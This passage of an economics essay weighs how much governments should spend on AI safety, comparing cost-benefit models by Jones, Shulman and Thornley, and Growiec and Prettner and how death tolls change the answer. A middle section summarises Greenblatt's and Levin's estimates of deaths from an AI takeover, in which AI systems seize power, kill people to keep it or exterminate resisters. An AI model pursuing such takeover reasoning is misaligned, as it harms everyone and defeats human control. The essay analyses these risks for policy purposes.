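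In some cases the agent should spend nothing, and Jones derives a simple approximate test for this. The test starts with the value of removing all the removable risk. The agent is about 40 and has 40 years to live, but only 30 will remain when the danger comes, so her life is then worth $7.5 million, or roughly 120 years of consumption after discounting. Half of the 1% baseline risk is removable, so removing it is worth 0.6 years of GDP (the model treats consumption and GDP as the same). The test multiplies this value by ξ and T, and if the result is below 1, the first dollar is not worth spending. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1, so some spending is worthwhile. If the risk were 0.1%, the result would be 0.3 and the best budget would be zero.

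Since the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input at random from a range. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from none to all, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the VSL from $5 million to $15 million and the period from 5 to 20 years. On average, the best budget was 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33% of the simulations and at least 1% of GDP in 65%. When Jones raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average budget rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of simulations with a budget of zero fell to 13%.

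### The cost of ten years of spending

These results contradict the VSL calculation that Jones began with. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years uses 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It cuts each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life, so the agent pays four times what the safety is worth to her. By Jones's own figure, removing all the removable risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP, yet in the baseline she spends more than two and a half times that and removes only two-thirds of that risk.

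The mismatch seems to come from how the model handles time. In the risk formula, all ten years of spending reduce the danger. But the agent's lost consumption is counted only once, as if she gave up 15.8% of a single year's income, and the value of her life is also measured in years of consumption. The model therefore weighs the benefit of ten years of safety spending against the cost of one year.

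The correction is to count the loss in all ten years, which removes T from the test for spending nothing. The baseline then gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, below the 1 needed to justify any spending. The same result follows without the model, because spending a year's GDP on safety would remove half of a risk worth 0.6 years of GDP. The best budget is zero in all eleven rows of the table that count only present people. In the last row, where the agent also values a future generation, it is about 5% of GDP.

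With the other baseline inputs unchanged, the best budget in the corrected model is zero unless the risk over the decade is above roughly 2.4%. The best budget is 1% of GDP a year at a risk of 2.6%, 8.3% at 5%, and 15.8% at 10%, so Jones's original answer is right for a risk ten times as large as the one he assumed. A rough calculation with the ranges he used in his simulations suggests that the best budget would be zero about 85% of the time, instead of 33%. If the risk could be as high as 10%, it would be zero about half the time.

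The published version of Jones's paper, a 2025 chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, seems to keep the original results. Its abstract repeats the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even without counting future generations. The main change is that experts' worries now concern "the next decade or two" instead of the next decade. In an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones still recommends at least 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, and the average from the simulations is still slightly more than 8%.

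None of this affects Shulman and Thornley's calculation, which compares the full cost with the full benefit. They and Jones disagree because they make very different assumptions about how much spending reduces risk. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would cut the risk from AI by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley cautiously assume the same sum would cut the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 points, more than 20 times as much, although most of their money goes to preventing pandemics. Their package fails the cost-benefit test if Jones's guess is closer to the truth, but if theirs is closer, the agent in his model should certainly spend something.

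### Which inputs have evidence behind them

The value of a statistical life is the best-supported input, and the range in Jones's simulations includes the US Department of Transportation's current figure. The discount rate and the rate at which the pain of losing consumption rises are also conventional, though economists argue about both.

The evidence for the size of the risk is weaker. Jones cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 AI researchers, in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His 1% is lower, but the survey's figures included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction and weren't limited to the next ten years. If half of a 5% risk fell in the coming decade, and all of it were a risk of death, the ten-year risk would be 2.5%, just above the corrected model's threshold of 2.4%.

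There is no evidence for the values of φ and ξ, which together describe how effective the spending would be. Jones acknowledges this and lets both vary across nearly their whole possible range. He ended his August 2025 slides by asking what would count as effective mitigation, such as slowing down and investing in safety research, or building only narrow systems, for example for medical research. The recommended budget depends heavily on effectiveness. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate 99% of the removable risk instead of half, the corrected model recommends spending about 2% of GDP a year even at a 1% risk.

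Past spending on AI safety is of little help here because there has been so little of it. The 1% of GDP that Jones recommends is more than 6,000 times the upper end of Ord's estimate of spending in 2020, and ξ describes what would happen if spending were 100% of GDP. The number of people who can do this research would be a constraint long before spending reached that level.

The risk formula also uses one number for the effectiveness of all spending, so the first billion dollars can't be much better value than the hundred-billionth. In practice, a government would probably start with whatever worked best, such as testing dangerous systems before release, and get much less from later spending. The model can therefore underestimate the benefit of a small budget and overestimate the benefit of a huge one.

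In the slides, Jones says that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year, is straightforward to justify. Over ten years that is $1 trillion. With his discounting and his adjustment for age, the spending would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.045 percentage points, or 1 in 2,200, to break even. That is about a twentieth of a 1% risk, and four times the reduction his baseline formula predicts for $1 trillion. I think the case for spending this much is plausible but hardly straightforward.

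In the model, x can be any sacrifice of consumption, including output lost by slowing AI down as well as research grants. The model doesn't specify who would make the sacrifice. Jones notes that the companies building AI impose risks on everyone else, and compares their race to a prisoner's dilemma in which each company fears that slowing down alone would achieve nothing. He suggests taxing the specialised chips that AI runs on and using the revenue for safety research.

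### How much risk Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts

Jones assumes that AI is coming and asks what to spend on making it safer. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether it should come at all. In their model, a benevolent planner chooses between two futures. In one, people stay in charge and the economy grows at 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over decision-making. It kills everyone at once with probability p, and otherwise the economy grows much faster for ever. The planner is indifferent when (1 − p) times the value of the fast-growth future equals the value of the slow-growth one.

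Their central assumptions are a 3% discount rate, growth of 30% a year after the takeover, and a risk aversion of 1.5. Under these assumptions, the planner accepts the gamble only if p is below 0.28%. (One passage prints this as 0.0028%, but the table behind it gives a probability of 0.0028.) Risk aversion measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When it is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption alone can make life, so a planner whose people are already near that limit has little to gain from explosive growth and would lose everything in an extinction.

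The highest extinction risk the planner will accept depends heavily on risk aversion. It is 45% if risk aversion is 1 and about 1 in 87,000 if it is 2. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge this sensitivity, and they prefer a value of 1.5 because most estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1.

A less visible assumption matters nearly as much. Their published numbers come out only if people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum they need to survive, the ratio you would get by measuring consumption in dollars a year and setting the minimum at one dollar. People that rich are almost at the ceiling already. At this setting, a year of being alive is worth about 430 times a year's consumption, whereas Jones's $10 million, spread over forty years, makes it about 4.5 times. Adjusting the planner's formula to match Jones's value, and changing nothing else, raises the highest acceptable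 risk from 0.28% to about 20%. I don't think 20% is right either, because it relies on 30% growth continuing for ever, but the 0.28% is clearly not a firm result.

Growiec and Prettner's planner also counts people who haven't been born. Their formula adds up the satisfaction of the average person in every future year, giving later years less weight at the discount rate. At a discount rate of 3%, about 30% of the total weight falls on years more than four decades away, and at their lowest rate, 0.2%, more than 90% does. Jones also writes V as an endless sum, but he sets its size from the VSL of a 40-year-old American, so in practice it covers one person's remaining life.

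They also find that if AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, the planner would still build it as long as extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. Someone who counted only present people would have no reason to care whether it came after 150 years or 196, because everyone now alive would be dead by then. Their estimates therefore can't support the claim that present people's interests alone justify action, although a 3% rate keeps the weight on unborn people fairly small.

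Growiec and Prettner also estimate what the planner would pay to make AI safe, using a risk aversion of 1 to be conservative. To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever. If there is a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction fifty years later, the planner would still give up at least 10%. They conclude that the world underinvests in AI safety on a colossal scale. But like Jones's $100,000 per person, these figures are the value of removing the risk completely, and their model doesn't include how spending would affect the risk.

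A 2026 revision of their paper responds briefly to Jones, who treats the danger as a single event. They argue that an AI system that is safe at first could become dangerous decades later if people can no longer correct its goals. If only people alive today count, delay makes the loss smaller, since many of them would die of other causes first. For a planner who also counts later generations, the loss shrinks only through discounting.

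A high risk of extinction could make people less willing to pay to prevent it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, study extinction risk as a source of impatience. People who think the world may end soon have less reason to save for a future they might not see, and safety spending is a form of saving. The discount factor in Jones's model works the same way, because any other danger that might kill the agent first lowers the value of surviving AI. He leaves such dangers out of his calibration because he considers them small.

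## How recommended spending changes when fewer than everyone dies

Shulman and Thornley's calculation assumes a disaster that kills five-ninths of the population, the smallest share that fits their definition of a global catastrophe, while Jones's assumes one that kills everyone. Neither tries other shares. Both are simple enough to rerun with different shares and every other input unchanged to show how much of the case for spending remains if a disaster leaves some or most people alive.

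### The $400 billion package

In Shulman and Thornley's calculation, the benefit is proportional to the number of deaths, so we can calculate it for extinction and scale it down for smaller death tolls. Their cautious inputs are a 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk, $7 million per life and a 7% discount rate. If the disaster would kill all 330 million Americans, the cut prevents 330,000 deaths on average. Preventing those deaths is worth $2.31 trillion, or $1.17 trillion after discounting over ten years. The table also uses their preferred inputs, which are a 0.5-percentage-point cut, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate.

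| Mortality share | Benefit, cautious inputs | Benefit ÷ $400 billion cost | Benefit, preferred inputs | Benefit ÷ $400 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,174 billion | 2.9 | $14.5 trillion | 36 |
| 90% | $1,057 billion | 2.6 | $13.0 trillion | 33 |
| 56% (five-ninths) | $652 billion | 1.6 | $8.0 trillion | 20 |
| 50% | $587 billion | 1.5 | $7.2 trillion | 18 |
| 25% | $294 billion | 0.7 | $3.6 trillion | 9 |
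| 10% | $117 billion | 0.3 | $1.4 trillion | 3.6 |
| 3% | $35 billion | 0.1 | $0.4 trillion | 1.1 |

(The five-ninths row is slightly above Shulman and Thornley's $646 billion because they round down the cut in each American's risk.)

With the cautious inputs, the package stops paying for itself when the mortality share falls below about 34%. The threshold is 27% if the package costs the $319.6 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise instead of the $400 billion they round up to. It is about 43% if the government counts only the four-fifths of the benefit that goes to Americans already alive in 2025. If the government values years of life at $100,000 each instead of lives at $7 million, the threshold is 54%, so the package only just passes at a mortality share of five-ninths (about 56%).

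Under the preferred inputs, the package is justified as long as an AI catastrophe would kill at least about 3% of the population. That is roughly 9 million American deaths, more than seven times the 1.2 million confirmed from Covid-19.

The case for the $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI depends much less on the number of deaths. On the cautious inputs, the spending breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by 0.00085 percentage points, the risk of a disaster that kills five-ninths of people by 0.0015 points, or the risk of one that kills a tenth by 0.0085 points. If the risk of a disaster that kills a tenth were as high as the 1.05% per decade that Ord's estimates imply for an AI existential catastrophe, the spending would break even by removing less than a hundredth of that risk.

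### A selfish agent who might survive

The agent in Jones's model cares only about her own death, so a 1% risk of a disaster that kills half of all people is a 0.5% risk to her, provided she is as exposed as everyone else. That lowers her safety budget from 15.8% of income to 8.3%.

Solving his equation for other shares gives the middle column below. The last column uses the corrected model, which counts the cost of all ten years of spending, and a 5% risk, because a 1% risk justifies no spending there. (At a 10% risk, the corrected model gives the same budgets as the middle column.)

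| Mortality share | Budget, published model, 1% risk | Budget, corrected model, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.8% of GDP a year | 8.3% of GDP a year |
| 90% | 14.7% | 7.2% |
| 56% | 9.5% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| 25% | 0.6% | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |

Recommended spending falls faster than the share of people killed, especially in the corrected model. There, moving from extinction to a disaster that kills half of people cuts spending by more than nine-tenths. At a 5% risk, recommended spending is zero once the share killed falls below about 47%. In the published model at a 1% risk, the threshold is about 24%. So in Jones's model, unlike Shulman and Thornley's, a moderate change in the share killed can change the recommendation from a huge programme to almost none.

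### Smaller disasters may be more likely

Both tables keep the probability constant while the number of deaths falls. That probably makes the case for preventing mass death look weaker than it is, because killing everyone is harder than killing a large number of people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people live far apart and in different circumstances, and that some may be able to adapt after even an unprecedented disaster. Evidence that AI could start a global disaster is therefore not enough to show that it could cause extinction, which also requires an explanation of why no one would survive.

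Forecasters consider an AI-caused catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, more likely than AI-caused extinction. According to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2.1% and the chance of extinction at 0.38%. The median AI expert said 12% and 3%. The catastrophe figures include extinction, so subtracting the medians gives a rough estimate of the chance of a catastrophe that doesn't cause extinction, about 1.7% for superforecasters and 9% for experts.

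On the superforecasters' numbers, AI disasters short of extinction account for more expected deaths than extinction does if they kill more than about 22% of people on average. On the experts' numbers, the threshold is 33%. If these disasters kill half of people on average, counting every AI catastrophe instead of extinction alone makes expected deaths about three times as high on the superforecasters' numbers and two and a half times as high on the experts'. Counting mass death in addition to extinction therefore increases the benefit of prevention, and it better describes what a safety programme would prevent. The benefit would shrink if "most people die" replaced "everyone dies" at the same probability.

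The size of the risk also depends on how quickly AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a median probability of 0.08% that an AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people by 2030 if progress is slow, and 1% if it is rapid. If a tenth of people die, the $10 billion AI programme needs to cut the risk by 0.0085 percentage points, which is about a ninth of the whole risk in the slow case and less than a hundredth in the rapid one. I would not call the programme easy to justify if progress is slow, unless the catastrophe would kill well over a tenth of people.

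The number most often quoted in public debate is "p(doom)", which people who work on AI use for their best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe. Some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation, according to Axios's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). If someone's 10% is half extinction and half collapses that kill 40% of people, the catastrophe would kill 70% of people on average. A calculation that treats the whole 10% as extinction would then overstate the benefit of prevention by about 43%.

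### Losses among the survivors

A calculation that counts only deaths leaves out the harm to survivors, which can be large. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. That estimate was based on 625,000 deaths, which at $7 million each account for about $4.4 trillion, little more than a quarter of the total.

Survivors of a disaster that killed half the population could also suffer large losses. A survivor who lost half of the average American's $56,000 of yearly consumption for thirty years would be $840,000 worse off before discounting, or 12% of the $7 million value of a life used in the cautious calculation. If every survivor lost that much, the $400 billion package would break even if the disaster killed about 25% of the population, instead of 34%. These figures leave out grief and the hardship of living without working hospitals or courts.

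Counting survivors' losses narrows the gap between mass death and extinction, since extinction leaves no survivors. With the 12% figure, extinction is about 1.6 times as bad as a disaster that kills five-ninths of people, compared with 1.8 times when only deaths count. If the survivors' lives were barely worth living, the gap would almost disappear. For people now alive, mass death could even be worse than extinction if survivors ended up in conditions worse than death.

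### Countries that escape the worst

Shulman and Thornley assume that everyone is equally likely to die, which is true by definition in an extinction. In a smaller disaster, a government that is counting deaths among its own citizens needs to know who dies as well as how many. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a disaster could in principle kill nearly 96% of humanity without killing any Americans.

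If a disaster kills a quarter of the world, how much a country should spend on reducing the risk depends on how many of its own people would die. If Americans die at the average rate, the cautious estimate of the package's benefit is $294 billion, and the United States shouldn't buy it. If the disaster is a war in which 60% of Americans die, the estimate rises to about $705 billion, and the United States should buy it. A distant country that exports food might expect to lose 5% of its people in the same war, so hardly any of the spending would be worthwhile for its government.

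This affects cooperation as well as national budgets. A government has less reason to share the cost of preventing a disaster if it expects its own people to survive. The threat of extinction may therefore make cost-sharing easier to negotiate, because no country would be spared, even though extinction adds little to the number of deaths. But a government might overestimate its chances of being spared, in which case this advantage would depend on whether it believed the warning of extinction.

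### Greenblatt's estimate of deaths after an AI takeover

The share of people who would die is especially hard to guess for the disaster that AI safety advocates worry about most, in which AI systems seize effectively all power against their developers' intentions. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that such a takeover would kill about 50% of people now alive in expectation, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

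Most of the deaths in his estimate are side effects. Once in control, AI systems might expand industry fast enough to make the planet uninhabitable, for instance by boiling the oceans. He thinks this would kill around 30% of people in expectation. The systems might also kill people to win or keep power, which he expects to kill about 25% if industry hasn't already caused extinction. Deliberate hostility adds a little more. Altogether, he estimates a 25% chance that everyone dies and an average of 35% dead in the remaining cases, so about 51% of people die in expectation.

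He does not go higher because keeping people alive would be a very small sacrifice for the AI systems. They could put everyone in shelters while they expanded, which he thinks would probably delay them by less than a month and reduce the resources they could eventually reach by well under a billionth. A very slight motive would be enough, and he thinks there is about an 85% chance that one exists. It could come from the systems' own preferences, or from the prospect of trade with another party, such as an alien civilisation, that wanted humans to survive.

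In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader objected that caring slightly about something doesn't usually lead to spending a slight share on it. A person who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys peaches, rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. In the same way, an AI system that mildly preferred a living Earth might prefer one more galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he meant the kind of caring that stops most people from killing everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy, however good the galaxy is. That motive is coherent, but the two disagree about whether training would produce it. Greenblatt has since become less optimistic, and now puts the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity at perhaps 35%.

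Another reader thought an AI system might take over by provoking a nuclear war. Greenblatt guessed that a large exchange would kill under a quarter of people, far fewer than Rodriguez's estimate implies. The world average would be a poor guide for the American government, since the United States would be a main target.

Greenblatt's 50% share of people killed is slightly below the five-ninths that Shulman and Thornley use as a minimum. If his numbers are right, Shulman and Thornley overstate the deaths from an AI takeover by about a tenth. Cutting the risk of a takeover by 0.1 percentage points would then be worth $587 billion on their cautious inputs.

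### Levin's all-or-nothing prediction

In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, John-Clark Levin expects advanced AI to kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone. He gives a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, a 63% chance that it kills under 1% of people, and an 8% chance of something in between. If takeover happens, he expects about 89% of people to die. That figure is consistent with the others if takeover covers both the 29% and the 8%, and the in-between cases kill half of humanity on average.

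Levin's main argument is that people would resist desperately, whereas Greenblatt's incidental deaths require them to stay passive while the oceans heat up. Levin thinks that either people would win early, or the AI system would exterminate them to end the threat. He adds that defences tend to hold until they fail completely. For example, a pandemic stays manageable while hospitals and drug factories are working, but deaths can jump more than tenfold when they stop.

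He also compares takeover to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone aboard, and only crashes within a narrow range of speeds and angles kill about half the passengers. This comparison is weaker than his other arguments because everyone on a plane is in the same crash, while humanity is spread over several continents with different climates and food supplies. But an AI system, unlike a crash, could search for survivors to kill.

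Finally, Levin argues that AI systems may not be rational. When current systems defy people, he says, they have usually slipped into a hallucinatory or malicious persona, so a future system might never work out that keeping humans alive would take few resources. This counts against Greenblatt's optimism, but an erratic system might also fail to kill everyone, which would produce the in-between outcomes Levin considers unlikely.

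For a government that multiplies deaths by the value of a statistical life (VSL), only the expected number of deaths matters. The certain death of half the population counts the same as a 50% chance that everyone dies. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth 1.8 times as much at Levin's 89% as at Greenblatt's 50%.

The shape does affect which measures are worth funding. Greenblatt notes that failed takeover attempts could kill many people, for example through a pandemic, so measures that stop those attempts would save lives even if a takeover succeeded later. If Levin is right, measures that limit the damage of a takeover already under way will rarely help, and money is better spent strengthening detection and defence early.

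### When the mortality share tips a decision

Greenblatt argues that moderate disagreements about the expected death toll should change few actions. On typical worldviews, he says, it shouldn't matter much whether an AI takeover kills 25% of people in expectation or 90%, and Levin agrees for most worldviews. Greenblatt argues this partly because humans would lose control of the future in either case. That reason doesn't apply to a government that counts only deaths, so for such a government the claim depends on how much the difference in expected deaths changes recommended spending.

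Mass death is enough to justify cheap programmes. On the cautious inputs, if a takeover is expected to kill 90% of people, the $10 billion AI programme is worth its cost if it cuts a 1.05% takeover risk by about 1 part in 1,100. If the expected share is 25%, the required cut is about 1 part in 310. Anyone who thinks the programme works at all will probably think it meets both thresholds.

The case for very large budgets depends on what share of people would die. In the corrected version of Jones's model, with a 10% takeover risk, optimal spending is 14.7% of GDP a year if 90% of people would die and 0.6% if 25% would. For the American economy, those shares are roughly $4.6 trillion and $190 billion a year.

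For any fixed programme in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, the benefit-cost ratio is the ratio for a disaster that kills everyone, multiplied by the share of people who would die. If that share is five-ninths, the decision changes only if the original ratio was between 1 and 1.8. If it is 90%, the range is 1 to 1.11. Few programmes fall inside a range that narrow, and the other inputs are less certain than that. The Department of Transportation's 2021 range for the value of a statistical life ran from about $7 million to $16.5 million, a factor of 2.4. Forecasts of AI-caused extinction by 2100 often run from 0 to 10%, according to a RAND researcher writing in Scientific American, whose team doubted that such predictions were much use to policymakers.

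But for some programmes, the decision does depend on what share of people would die. Shulman and Thornley consider a $1 trillion programme that cuts risk by 0.1 percentage points too expensive for the United States alone. On their cautious inputs, they are right if the mortality share is five-ninths, because the benefit to Americans is then $652 billion. If the disaster would kill everyone, the benefit is $1.17 trillion, and the United States should pay for the whole programme even if no other country contributes. The decision changes at a mortality share of about 85%.

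## Whether the value of a statistical life can be applied to billions of deaths at once

The calculations so far all multiply hundreds of millions of deaths by a value of a statistical life (VSL) that economists estimated from small, separate risks. One roofer's fall, for example, doesn't make anyone else more likely to fall. An AI disaster, by contrast, could kill billions of people within months, and a government might spend a noticeable share of national income to prevent it.

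Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, point out that at the value of a statistical life (VSL) American agencies use, the lives of the whole US population are worth about $3,000 trillion. They put the present value of everything the country will produce over the next forty years at about $800 trillion. They warn that when many lives are at stake, adding up individual VSLs overstates what society would pay to save them.

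### Nobody can pay more than they have

A worker who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death has a VSL of $10 million, but she would not pay $10 million to escape certain death, because she doesn't have it. To see how fast the amount she would pay falls behind the VSL as the risk grows, suppose that her satisfaction from consuming a share c of her lifetime wealth is 8 − 1/c, and that it is zero if she dies. Her satisfaction is 7 if she keeps all her wealth, and each dollar she gives up lowers it by more than the last. These numbers make her VSL seven times her lifetime wealth, the average that Martin and Pindyck take from the research. For a typical American, that means a VSL of $11.2 million and lifetime consumption of $1.6 million.

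The most she would pay to remove a risk p is the share x of her wealth that makes a safe life with less money exactly as good as the gamble with all of it:

8 − 1/(1 − x) = (1 − p) × 7

This gives x = 7p / (1 + 7p).

| Risk of death removed | VSL × risk | Most she would pay | Share of her wealth | Payment per expected death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,120 | $1,119 | 0.07% | $11.2 million |
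| 0.1% | $11,200 | $11,100 | 0.7% | $11.1 million |
| 1% | $112,000 | $105,000 | 6.5% | $10.5 million |
| 10% | $1.1 million | $660,000 | 41% | $6.6 million |
| 50% | $5.6 million | $1.2 million | 78% | $2.5 million |
| 100% | $11.2 million | $1.4 million | 87.5% | $1.4 million |

The objection is correct for large risks but makes almost no difference for small ones. Shulman and Thornley's package cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points and costs about $1,200 per person, which puts it near the top of the table. The amount each person would pay to reduce her own risk doesn't depend on whether 330 million other people face the same risk. Martin and Pindyck defend their use of the VSL for pandemics on the grounds that even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small probability of death. The $3,000 trillion figure would be relevant only if extinction were certain.

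The package would also be worth its cost at a somewhat lower VSL. With the other cautious inputs unchanged, it breaks even at about $4.3 million per life if the disaster would kill five-ninths of people, and at about $2.4 million if it would kill everyone. Martin and Pindyck similarly reduced the VSL from seven times lifetime consumption to two or three times, and found that Americans would still pay 4% to 9% of their consumption every year to eliminate major pandemics.

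There is little evidence on what people would pay to avoid certain death. Martin and Pindyck cite a study by Julien Hugonnier and colleagues, who used the health spending of about 8,000 people to estimate the value of a statistical life at $8.4 million and the "gunpoint" value, the most a person would pay to avoid certain death, at only $447,000.

What economists call the "dead anyway" effect works in the opposite direction. Someone who will probably die soon has little reason to hold on to her money, so she will pay more for each unit of risk removed. With the satisfaction rule above, a person who already faces a 10% risk of death has a VSL about 11% higher than someone who faces none, and at a 50% risk it doubles. Normally the wish to leave money to her children weakens this effect, but it would not do so in an extinction, because no children would survive to inherit.

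Jones's model already includes the income limit, since his agent minds each lost dollar more than the last. A rough approximation gives optimal safety spending of 40% of GDP a year, while the exact solution gives 15.8%. Most of the difference comes from diminishing returns to safety spending, which bring the 40% down to about 21%. The income limit accounts for the rest. The same is true in the corrected version of his model at a 10% risk. So even for a budget this large, the income limit lowers optimal spending by about a quarter, and it can't make a worthwhile programme worthless.

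### Several large projects at once

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that it can be wrong for a government to prevent every one of several disasters, even if preventing each one passes a cost-benefit test. When the projects are large, each one makes the country poorer and so makes the next one harder to afford.

In their simplest example, two disasters are certain to happen at a future date unless someone stops them, and each would halve everyone's consumption. Consumption today is 1, and consuming c gets a score of −1/c, so scores closer to zero are better. Stopping either disaster costs 35% of consumption today and 35% at the later date.

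If the government does nothing, people consume 1 today and 0.25 later, for a total score of −1 − 4 = −5. If it stops one disaster, they consume 0.65 today and 0.325 later, and the score improves to −4.62. If it stops both, they pay 35% twice and consume about 0.42 on each date, for a score of −4.73. The best policy is to stop exactly one. Yet each project passes a cost-benefit test when considered alone, because people would pay up to 40% of their consumption to stop either disaster and stopping it costs 35%.

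The result changes if each disaster kills half the population and leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged. On the same scale, a dead person scores −8, which corresponds to a VSL of seven times wealth. If the government does nothing, only a quarter of the population survives both disasters.

| Policy | Each disaster halves consumption | Each disaster kills half the people |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −5.00 | −7.25 |
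| Stop one | −4.62 | −6.31 |
| Stop both | −4.73 | −4.73 |

When the disasters kill people, the government should stop both, and the second project does more good than the first. Stopping one disaster raises the survival rate from 25% to 50%, and stopping the other then raises it to 100%. Preventing an AI takeover is worth less to someone who will probably die in a pandemic first, so each kind of safety spending makes the other more valuable, even though they compete for money.

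Pindyck and Martin (2017), in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, consider a virus that arrives once every fifty years on average and kills about 5% of people, together with nuclear terrorism, which happens twice as often and mainly destroys wealth. They assume that preventing each would permanently cost 5% of consumption. In six of their eight cases with both threats, the best policy is to prevent both. The other two cases assume that people dislike losing income very strongly. It is best to prevent only the terrorism in the one where the VSL is also just three times lifetime consumption, and only the virus in the one where the population isn't growing.

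Even so, small budgets can add up. In a 2015 paper, Martin and Pindyck consider many identical dangers, each of which is worth 2% of consumption to remove and costs 1.5% to remove. Under their rule, society should remove only 17 of them, or 6 if people dislike losing income much more strongly. Dealing with dangers in order of size can also go wrong. In one of their examples, the best single project costs a third of consumption, but two smaller projects together do more good for a similar sacrifice, so the best set leaves out the first project.

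None of this changes the answer much for Shulman and Thornley's package, which costs about 0.13% of American GDP a year, too little to make the country noticeably poorer. The disasters are also unlikely, so the chance that the same person would have died in two of them is tiny. But a government that planned to spend 8% or 15.8% of GDP on AI safety would have to decide at the same time what to do about pandemics and nuclear war, since all three would draw on the same money.

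### A million deaths in one event

Some people think that one accident that kills a thousand people is worse than a thousand accidents that kill one person each. Dutch guidelines for hazardous industrial sites reflect this view. An accident that could kill 10 people should happen less than once in 100,000 years, and one that could kill 100 should happen less than once in 10 million years. An accident that could kill 10 times as many people must therefore be 100 times rarer.

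If governments valued all deaths this way, with the loss growing with the square of the number of deaths, extinction would look worse than it does in the tables above. But the gap between extinction and mass death would still be fairly small. Extinction would be 1.23 times as bad as a disaster that kills 90% of people, and 3.2 times as bad as one that kills five-ninths. The comparison with ordinary deaths would change enormously. At $7 million for a single death, removing a one-in-a-billion chance of losing all 330 million Americans would be worth about $760 trillion, or more than twenty years of American GDP, so a rule designed for chemical plants can't sensibly be applied to whole countries.

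Giving large death tolls extra weight also conflicts with a common idea of fairness, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980. Suppose a hazard will kill one of two people on average. In one version, the first person will certainly die and the second is safe. In the other, each has a separate 50% chance of dying. Most people think the second version is fairer. But it has a 25% chance that both die and a 25% chance that neither does, so anyone who prefers it accepts a chance of two deaths over the certainty of one. Keeney proved that, when risks are independent, anyone who always prefers to spread a fixed amount of risk more evenly must accept a higher chance of a large death toll, and so can't also give large death tolls extra weight.

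One response to Keeney's proof is to treat fairness as a separate consideration, as the philosopher John Broome does in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon* (2024). He thinks fairness can be a reason to hold a lottery over whose life to save, even when saving a particular person would do the most good. If he is right, we can't infer from the preference for equal risks how bad two deaths are compared with one. Keeney's proof then no longer counts against giving extra weight to catastrophes, though that doesn't give us a reason to add the weight.

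Survey evidence mostly supports counting every death the same, however many people die at once. In the 1990s, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes found that people in Britain would pay about 50% more to prevent a death on the London Underground than one on the roads. This seemed to be because passengers have so little control on the Underground, and the researchers found little support for a premium on large accidents. Christoph Rheinberger's experiments, published in 2010, also gave no support to the extra weight that many agencies put on large accidents. But these studies covered accidents with at most hundreds of deaths, and the answers may not hold for billions.

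A large disaster also harms survivors in ways that separate accidents don't. If a government counts those losses directly, it doesn't need to multiply the deaths by an extra factor.

### Whether extinction sets a ceiling

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that for some risks the expected loss has no upper limit. He was writing about climate change, and economists call his result the dismal theorem. It depends on how fast probability falls and harm grows as outcomes get worse. Suppose a disaster might halve consumption, halve it again, and so on, with each further halving half as likely as the last. On the −1/c scale, each halving doubles the harm. Each possible outcome then adds about the same amount to the expected loss. Because there are infinitely many outcomes, the expected loss is infinite, and society should apparently pay almost anything to reduce the risk.

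The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The probability of outcomes has to fall slowly as they become more extreme, and the harm has to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that society would pay an unlimited amount to remove any chance of zero consumption, however tiny. But people accept a small risk of death when they cross the road, and governments spend very little on protection against asteroids.

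Weitzman noted that a floor under consumption would make the answer finite. He tied the floor to something like the VSL for the whole of civilisation, and worried that nobody knows how large that value is. If we count only people now alive, we have an estimate. Leaving aside fates worse than death, the worst thing that can happen to each of them is to die, and the VSL puts a finite value on that. All current American lives come to $4.7 quadrillion, so removing a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is worth at most $4.7 million. That is about the cost of a small research project, so tiny probabilities can't dominate the budget.

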